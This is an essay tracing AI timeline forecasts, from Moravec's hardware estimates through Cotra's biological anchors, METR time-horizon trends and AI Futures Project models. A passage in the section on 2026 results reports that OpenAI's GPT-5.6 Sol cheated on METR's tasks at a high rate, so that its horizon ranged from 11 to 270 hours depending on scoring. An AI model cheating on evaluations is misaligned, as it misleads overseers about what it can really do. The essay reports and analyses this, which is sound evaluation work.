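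The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available at much lower cost. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000, which he forecast for the 2020s. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, personal computers of 1997 provided just over 100 MIPS, so they needed a millionfold increase, or 20 doublings, to reach 100 million. That would take until 2017 at the late-1990s pace of one doubling a year, until 2027 at the 1980s pace of one every 18 months, and until 2037 at the older pace of one every two years.

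The hardware Moravec forecast arrived roughly on time. A graphics card that costs one or two thousand dollars in the mid-2020s does about 10^14 arithmetic operations per second. An arithmetic operation is not quite the same as an instruction, but the forecast was very close for one made more than 25 years ahead. Buttazzo's memory forecast, made at about the same time, was too high by a factor of tens of thousands. Both men extrapolated from rapid growth, but Moravec happened to choose the quantity that kept growing fast.

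Moravec's account of how AI would arrive was less accurate. He thought AI research had to wait for cheap machines, but companies instead spent billions of dollars on expensive ones. A computer that performs 10^14 operations per second would need about 160,000 years to do the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. Moravec did foresee that manufacturers would train robots on large computers at the factory and copy the results into cheaper machines. He suggested factory computers 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, but one of those would still need about 160 years to train Grok 4. Capable models do now run on consumer graphics cards, but only because someone else paid to train them, using far more computation than the brain's speed would suggest.

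He also predicted the order in which machines would match human abilities. He pictured those abilities as a landscape slowly covered by rising water, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Chess did come early. But language models could hold a long, fluent conversation well before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen, so part of social interaction came before the other abilities on the peaks. Nobody could predict that from a single figure for the brain's total computing power.

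### Why his date kept moving

The 1998 estimate was the last of a series. Moravec (2004) described the earlier ones in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and the table lists them together.

| When he made it | Basis | Operations per second | Machine | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
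| Late 1970s | Same | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The last change came from noticing that brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal neurons, so the ratio of brain to retina is larger by volume than by cell count.

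Moravec's date slipped by more than 40 years, mostly because he assumed a smaller budget. In 1974 he found that transistors were getting a hundred times cheaper every decade. At that rate, the hundredfold rise in his estimate of the brain's speed adds ten years. The budget he assumed fell from a few billion dollars to a thousand, a factor of several million, which adds more than 30. As with Buttazzo's forecast, the date depends mostly on how much someone is willing to pay for the computer.

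Moravec knew from experience how much the computing power of AI programs depends on research budgets. Computers became vastly cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout, because research groups kept buying cheaper machines. They used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, and Moravec did not expect the budgets to go back up. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were already good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied that programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country once they had 10 to 100 MIPS. This is decent evidence that hardware had been holding AI back, though faster machines were not the only change, since programs that learned from examples replaced hand-written ones in the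 same years.

### From the brain's speed to a training budget

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would raise the world economy's growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30 per cent.

Cotra's calculation starts with the brain, which she put at about 10^15 FLOP per second, ten times Moravec's figure. Counting signals gives a similar number. She cites a companion report by Joe Carlsmith for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals per second. Nobody knows how many operations a program needs to do the work of one signal. At one operation each, the range includes both Moravec's estimate and Cotra's, and at 100 each it reaches 2 × 10^17. These estimates are therefore uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more, and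 the uncertainty is as much about what counts as a computation as about biology.

Cotra assumed that human engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution, so she gave the AI ten times the brain's computing speed, or 10^16 FLOP per second. To estimate its number of parameters, she started from the 1 to 100 operations per parameter that neural networks typically do each time they run. She expected 0.1 to 10 runs per second to be enough, since people speak about 2.5 words a second, read about four and react in a quarter of a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, which gives a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters.

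The training compute follows from

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations per "subjective second", the amount of experience a person has in one second. For a language model, this is the time it takes to process three or four words, according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that pass before training can provide feedback on whether the model did well. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, with K and α taken from theory and experiments.

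A simplified version with one example per parameter shows how much depends on H:

| Horizon | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 10^16 × 1 × 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^30 |
| One hour | 10^16 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 | 10^34 |
| One year | 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 3 × 10^14 | 10^38 |

Cotra's own medians run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The low end is close to the 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP that training a dense model with 10^14 parameters would take under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

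A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately. Cotra thought such short-horizon training could automate more than 5 per cent of valuable work, and in July 2020 she listed customer service and routine programming as candidates. But the benefits of some abilities, such as learning a new skill from very little practice, may become clear only over years. Evolution selected for these abilities over whole generations, and training might have to wait nearly as long for feedback. Cotra called the length of this wait, or horizon length, her biggest source of uncertainty.

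### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Cotra considered six hypotheses, or anchors, about how much compute training would take with 2020 methods. Three use the formula above with short, medium and long horizons, and the other three start from different biological facts.

The lifetime anchor is based on the assumption that machines could learn about as efficiently as children. A brain that does 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, does 10^24 in total. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, to get 10^27 FLOP, because existing models needed far more experience than people. GPT-3, for example, had trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes. She doubted this estimate because several companies could already have paid for a training run nearly that large, and someone would probably have tried it if it would produce transformative AI.

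In the genome anchor, the model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, but trains over horizons that average five years. At one example per parameter, training takes about 10^33 FLOP. As a test of this anchor, Cotra considered training a model with a tenth of a mouse's brainpower to learn new video games as fast as a person. This would cost about $2 million if a small set of parameters were enough, instead of $200 million with an ordinary network, but nobody had done it.

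The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation in every nervous system since the first animals with neurons, some 600 million years ago. It comes to about 10^41 FLOP. Nearly all of that computation took place in tiny worms, which vastly outnumber animals with larger brains.

Cotra then gave each anchor a weight. According to CeSIA, the short, medium and long horizons got 15, 30 and 20 per cent. Epoch AI reports that she kept 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was far too low, which leaves 25 per cent for the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors together.

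The extreme estimates affect the average less than one would expect. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between the lifetime estimate of 10^27 and the evolution estimate of 10^41 is 10^34, the same as the simplified figure for a one-hour horizon. Removing both hardly moves the middle of the distribution, though it does narrow the range. Still, a reader who thinks the worms in the evolution estimate are irrelevant will not find it very reassuring that the lifetime estimate offsets them.

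### When someone can afford it

The last step converts the requirement into a date. The largest training run a developer can afford depends on how much it will spend and how many operations a dollar buys, both of which grow over time. Transformative AI becomes affordable when that run is large enough to meet the requirement, which better algorithms steadily reduce.

Cotra (2022) gave the result as a roughly 15 per cent probability by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander reported it in *Biological Anchors* (2022) as 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

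Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, but she thought its halving time of 16 months was probably too fast for transformative AI. Researchers can tune a method directly to a narrow test with a clear score, but nobody could yet measure progress towards something that did not exist, and progress might have to happen separately in language, vision and movement. She therefore used a slower rate of about 30 per cent a year, or a halving every 2.6 years. She wrote that she had done very little research on this part and had spent less time on it than on any other main component, and that some readers would reasonably make the rate faster instead.

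Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extended the calculation. It also counts effective compute, and assumes that improving and scaling up current methods will be enough to reach human-level AI. It adds a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. Adding this loop moved the median forecast about a decade earlier, to the early 2040s.

### Two kinds of objection

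Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much computation one needs from how much the other uses. Chess supports his argument. Deep Blue and Kasparov reached the same level with very different amounts of search, and programs on ordinary phones have since become stronger than Deep Blue while examining far fewer positions.

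Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that an assumed steady rate of algorithmic progress would not account for. In 1900 nobody could build an aeroplane at any price, and by 1920 many people could, so a curve of falling aeroplane prices drawn in 1900 would have been useless. He argued that if current methods would not lead to AI until the 2050s, many people would look for better ones before then. He expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra's median.

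*Bio Anchors*, an online digest of Alexander's writing on the dispute, includes his paraphrase of an exchange in which a defender says the same method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too. In the paraphrase, Yudkowsky answers that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away. A stable date is an improvement on Moravec's, which slid by decades, but a consistent forecast can still be wrong, so the defender's point is only weak support for the method.

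Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, made a more modest defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the weaknesses people had pointed out to him but still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might come. This is a sensible way to use the evolution anchor, since it is hard to see why engineers would need more computation than evolution did. The defence is less useful for the early end of the forecast, because it doesn't help anyone who took the 10 per cent chance by 2031 as a real probability and planned around it.

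The blogger Nostalgebraist focused on how the spreadsheet worked rather than on the biology, and argued that the report's conclusion depended mainly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution, so the choice of anchor hardly matters. Nostalgebraist also said that the forecast for algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

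Four years after his first review, Alexander (2026) replied in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that every forecast has background conditions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that a model can still be useful when those conditions hold. He also thought that AI was on course to arrive before Moore's law ran out, which made the main complaint moot. But he conceded that Nostalgebraist was right about the structure. One or two poorly researched numbers did decide the result, and the remark about algorithms turned out to matter most.

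Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier pointed out that Cotra treated the falling price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed values, although her anchors covered a wide range. The model's range of dates was therefore too narrow, and it gave too little probability to early dates. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data.

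### One growth rate and ten years

In his 2026 review, Alexander compared the forecasts with measurements from Epoch AI, using a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox had published in 2025. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how many operations a dollar would buy, but they did not account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress. They expected about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch AI estimated 200 per cent, a threefold gain. By the review's figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

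The waiting-time formula shows what that does. Suppose that training transformative AI takes twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest run of 2020. Then

12 / log10 3.6 = 21.6 years

12 / log10 10.7 = 11.7 years.

A wait starting in 2020 ends in about 2042 in one case and 2032 in the other. The table shows the corrections one number at a time. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 gives the 2.8-fold forecast for physical compute.

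| | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, by the review's figures | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Forecast with the unadjusted AlexNet rate | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Measured compute only | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Measured algorithms only | 2.8-fold | 3.0-fold | 8.3-fold | 13 |
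| Both measured | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra assumed a slower rate of progress than the AlexNet study found, which added about four years to her forecast, so it would still have been well behind if she had used the study's rate. Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, and that progress is faster on harder targets.

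The faster rate also makes the choice of anchor matter less. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and by just under one year at 10.7-fold.

The figure of 3.6 for the forecast is somewhat doubtful. The review gives the same number for the measured growth of physical compute, and at a constant 3.6-fold a year from 2020, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take until 2042, years before Cotra's median. Crox put the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate it would take 30 years, until 2050, which fits Cotra's forecast much better. If 2.5 is right, the forecasters underestimated growth by even more than the review says.

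Alexander's threefold rate for algorithms, which replaces Cotra's weakest number, is itself one of the less certain numbers in the field. Patel and Han found a 1.6-fold rate, and work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that most of the gains depend on scale. With the measured rate for compute and a 1.6-fold rate for algorithms, the wait is 16 years, which is still much shorter than 22.

### Whether the rest of the forecast held up

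Alexander concludes that the report got nearly everything right but that one wrong parameter ruined its conclusion. As support, he notes that Davidson's model gives about 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch AI's figures. But Crox changed the training requirement as well as the growth rates. Faster growth alone moved the full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP alone moved it to 2032. Crox based that cut on an estimate that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. The two changes together gave late 2028, and 2030 was the average over faster and slower scenarios.

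Biological anchors are meant to supply the compute requirement, but Crox replaced it with a guess based on what current AI could do. Getting to 2030 therefore meant correcting the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, as well as correcting the growth rate. That makes it hard to argue that the result vindicates the biological part of the forecast.

So far, training runs have been large enough to test only the lowest anchor. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 were equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020. If it improved by 30 per cent a year, they were equivalent to 1.9 × 10^27. Both figures exceed the lifetime anchor's 10^27, and the world economy is not growing by 30 per cent a year, so Cotra was right to doubt that anchor. The short-horizon anchor, at 10^31, was still about 80 times the first figure and more than 5,000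 times the second.

Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, citing data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take skilled people. In February 2026 the best models could complete tasks of several hours, approaching a day. He reasons that a horizon of seconds was too short, because models can do tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the economy. But METR's time horizon measures what a trained model can do, while Cotra's horizon length measures the delay before feedback during training. The two can differ greatly, since a model that learned mostly from predicting the next word can complete tasks of an hour. Short-horizon training could therefore still be enough at 10^31 FLOP.

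Cotra estimated how much worse human engineering is than evolution using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a reader comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that these comparisons have almost nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have led to much the same estimate 20 years earlier or later. Alexander had not heard this objection before.

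His point matters because the forecast counts algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards. If she had applied the same penalty in 2010, ten years of progress would have lowered the requirement for 2020 by a factor of 14 at 30 per cent a year, or 59,000 at threefold a year. The faster algorithms improve, the more the result depends on an arbitrary starting year, so correcting the growth rate makes this problem worse.

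The review also finds that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has appeared. It treats the reasoning models of 2024 as a change in the trend too small to invalidate a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning brought a tenfold gain, which is only about one year of growth at the corrected rate, so by that measure Alexander is right. But much of the recent progress has come from the later stages of training, which Cotra's formula did not describe, and someone who expected a change in method could fairly count this as one. The disagreement is partly about how different a method has to be to count as more than "algorithmic progress", which neither side defined in advance.

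In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. Early in 2026, when she was working at METR, she wrote that her predictions from that January about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

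## What a slowdown in hardware growth does to a forecast

Cotra made her January 2026 predictions by extending a trend in what AI could already do. This method doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computation or of how much computation human-level AI needs, but it can still depend on hardware. If AI improved because developers used more computation every year, improvement will slow when growth in computation slows.

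### The length of tasks AI can complete

Cotra extended the trend in METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the horizon is measured. METR pays specialists to do software tasks, records how long they take and has an AI agent try the same tasks. It then fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the two hours measure how hard the task is for a person.

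The growth rate depends on which models and tasks are included. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, with twice as many that take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new set. A month of full-time work, about 170 hours, is five doublings from there. The table shows when horizons would reach a month if they kept doubling at METR's measured rates.

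| Models included | Doubling time | One-month tasks at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | mid-2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

On the old set of tasks, the last two doubling times were 165 and 109 days, so changing the tasks also changed the trend. METR had measurements of how long people took for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

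### Two equations for time horizon and compute

The computation used to train AI also grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so the trend in time horizon may simply reflect the trend in hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen in that case if compute grew more slowly. Their first equation is

Y = F(A × C).

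Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon, and they did not assume its shape. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is experimental compute, the computation researchers spend on trying out ideas. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If that ratio rises, algorithms improve faster, which makes A^β catch up. The growth rate therefore settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

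growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

In this model, steady algorithmic progress requires steady growth in experimental compute. If a company kept the same computers forever, its researchers would still find improvements, but each year's percentage gain would shrink towards zero.

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute.

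Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when training compute rises by 1 per cent and algorithms stay the same. The time horizon and compute had both grown at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these numbers, ten times as much compute makes the time horizon 7.7 times as long. Larger training runs contribute a factor of 2.8, and the algorithms that researchers find with the extra experiments contribute 2.7. A developer facing a slowdown therefore has both smaller training runs and fewer new algorithms than it otherwise would.

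### Testing the first equation

They checked whether γ is constant using two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes trained by nearly the same methods, so its models differ in compute but hardly in algorithms. They measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line.

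A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained models of every size on the same text, which was too little for the larger ones. Adjusting for this with the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues raised the share of variation explained to 95 per cent. The same slope implies that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

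Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, since it rests on two families of models. It also tests only the first equation. The larger Llama models show what extra training compute does when the algorithms stay the same, but not whether new algorithms come from computers or from people. The historical trend cannot settle that either, because AI companies' staff and budgets grew over the same years.

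### From 2029 to 2033

The team projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at the rate of the last forecast year, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at nearly the old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

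In this projection, AI reaches 50 per cent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80 per cent reliability seven years late. The second delay is longer because horizons at 80 per cent reliability are shorter than at 50 per cent, so they have more growing to do, and more of that growth happens after the slowdown begins. To see this with the waiting-time formula, suppose that horizons double every 7 months for three years and every 14 months after that.

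| Doublings needed | Months at the old rate | Months with the slowdown | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 7 | 49 | 62 | 13 |
| 9 | 63 | 90 | 27 |
| 11 | 77 | 118 | 41 |

Forecasters can ignore this slowdown if they expect an ability within three years, but it matters a great deal if they expect it in six.

The delays could also be longer. The points for the largest models still bent slightly downwards after the adjustment, which may mean that extra compute helps less at larger scales. When the team fitted a curve that allowed for this, the projected delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. The team therefore considers its main projection a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute diminish.

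### Whether experiments or researchers limit progress

The second equation has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues chose this form because computation is plausibly the main bottleneck and because it simplifies the result. It also rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress accelerates on the same hardware.

In an appendix, they tried a version with researchers. Research effort becomes

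E^(1−α) × L^α,

where L is research labour and α is about 0.67, again from an estimate for OpenAI. If staff grow 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. That is nearly the same result, but only because human staff grow slowly. Suppose that compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. By the same formula, research labour that grew nearly sevenfold a year would make up for the entire loss. No company can hire people that fast, but AI agents might provide the labour.

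The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR used an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold speed-up with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave speed-ups from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold.

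METR concluded that growth in training compute had not sped up enough to explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If that is right, labour matters a lot, and the simple version of the second equation is wrong. But outsiders can hardly check the guess, because METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than anyone would like.

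Researchers at OpenAI also answer as if labour matters. In a survey for OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median answer was that they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. If compute were the only constraint on their work, they should refuse to give up any of it. This is modest evidence, because people may answer a hypothetical question carelessly.

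Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report extended Cotra's model, argues in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that a doubling of the pace, mostly from extra labour, rules out the view that compute is already a hard limit. He adds that it does not show the pace can double again, since a shortage of experiments could start to limit progress later. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some algorithms help only in very large training runs, and adding researchers cannot replace those runs.

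Whitfill and colleagues' result therefore looks too strong for 2026, but it may become more accurate later. If agents make ideas easy to produce, the computers needed to test them become the scarce input.

### The projection against the results of 2026

It is too early to test the delay, because the projected slowdown begins around 2028. There is no sign that the slowdown has started early. In August 2026, the forecaster Brendan Halstead wrote that he expected more investment by AI companies than he had the previous December.

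The newest time horizons are hard to use as a test. Cotra recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that her own median forecast was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 already reached about 12 hours in February, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

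Cheating makes the problem worse, because the measured horizon depends on how it is scored. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and reports a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same way (METR, 2026). According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Doubling Opus 4.5's horizon every seven months gives 10.7 hours for that June. Depending on the scoring, the model was therefore either on the old trend or already past the one-month mark that the slowdown projection puts in 2033. The lower figure seems the better guide to what the model can do without cheating, though it might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had not cheated.

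The faster growth in horizons since 2024 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that horizons grow in proportion to compute, unless compute growth sped up by as much. One explanation is that companies began to scale up reinforcement learning rapidly in 2024. Redwood Research had warned that this boost might fade, and *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, predicted that slower growth would return in 2026 or 2027. If so, compute still drives the trend, but how companies divide it between kinds of training matters as well as the total.

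METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Gains have been largest where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful.

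AI agents have shorter time horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the forecasts based on METR's chart. In OpenAI's figures for October 2026, agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a 50 per cent horizon of about three hours or slightly less. Four months earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached a horizon of at least 11 hours on METR's tidier tasks.

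Naam also finds that horizons at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly inside OpenAI than the forecasts imply, but the same data show fast growth at lower success rates. In March, agents succeeded on 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they succeeded on 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. At that level of success, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. METR's chart is therefore a poor guide to the length of tasks agents can complete inside a company, but it may be a better guide to how fast that length grows.

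### A model with several inputs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to include both compute and research labour in its forecasts. It became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers.

The model behind *AI 2027* extended METR's chart in two ways. One was ordinary exponential growth. In the other, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for all the doublings, including the first, is

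4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. Even a model that could manage only a nanosecond of work in early 2025 would reach any finite target before 2029. In this version, the latest possible date depends far more on the chosen 10 per cent than on any measurement of AI.

Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, later allowed for uncertainty in the 10 per cent figure. He also agreed to drop the argument that the curve is supported by companies now releasing models sooner after training, because shorter release delays would make growth look faster than it was. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) still defends faster-than-exponential growth, on the grounds that if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point. That is a fair argument that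 the curve must turn upwards, but it gives no reason to expect this to happen this decade.

The new version, published in December 2025, kept METR's trend but let growth in compute and staff slow down. With Lifland's settings, the median date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed the five years to four changes:

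| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input | 1 year |

Part of the second change came from correcting mistakes. The old program had a bug in how it interpolated AI's contribution to research between present systems and a superhuman coder, and it did not account for better software getting harder to find. Modeling hardware more realistically accounted for up to two of the five years, a large effect for a forecast that started from measured AI ability.

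The shape of the curve mattered just as much. The model gave 2029 for an automated coder with the settings of Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. Plain exponential growth changed the date to 2034, and exponential growth with a doubling time of four months changed it to 2030.

The forecast dates soon moved earlier, partly because of new measurements. By the time of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one. This change was a judgement about the target rather than a measurement of progress towards it, and he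 made it because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Nobody knows which time horizon would be enough. For this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date an automated coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put this at 2 in August 2026, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought a factor of 20 would amount to an automated coder. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19:

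log2 19 × 5 months = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. All three methods produced similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but they had chosen the settings for all three and admitted that they might have leaned towards their existing views.

Uplift is also a measure of research labour. In surveys, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 1.25 in autumn 2025 and 4 about seven months later, equivalent to sevenfold growth a year. By the formula with α, growth at that rate would just about offset a halving of compute growth. The forecasters think employees probably overestimate their own speed-up, and programming is only one part of research, so true growth is likely to be lower.

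The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group reported that even its most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a speedup that large less than a 4 per cent chance by November 2026. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers at an AI company unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone was 2031.

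They reached 2027 by several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. Adding an estimate of the speed-up in May 2026 made the date later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at slightly less than half, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

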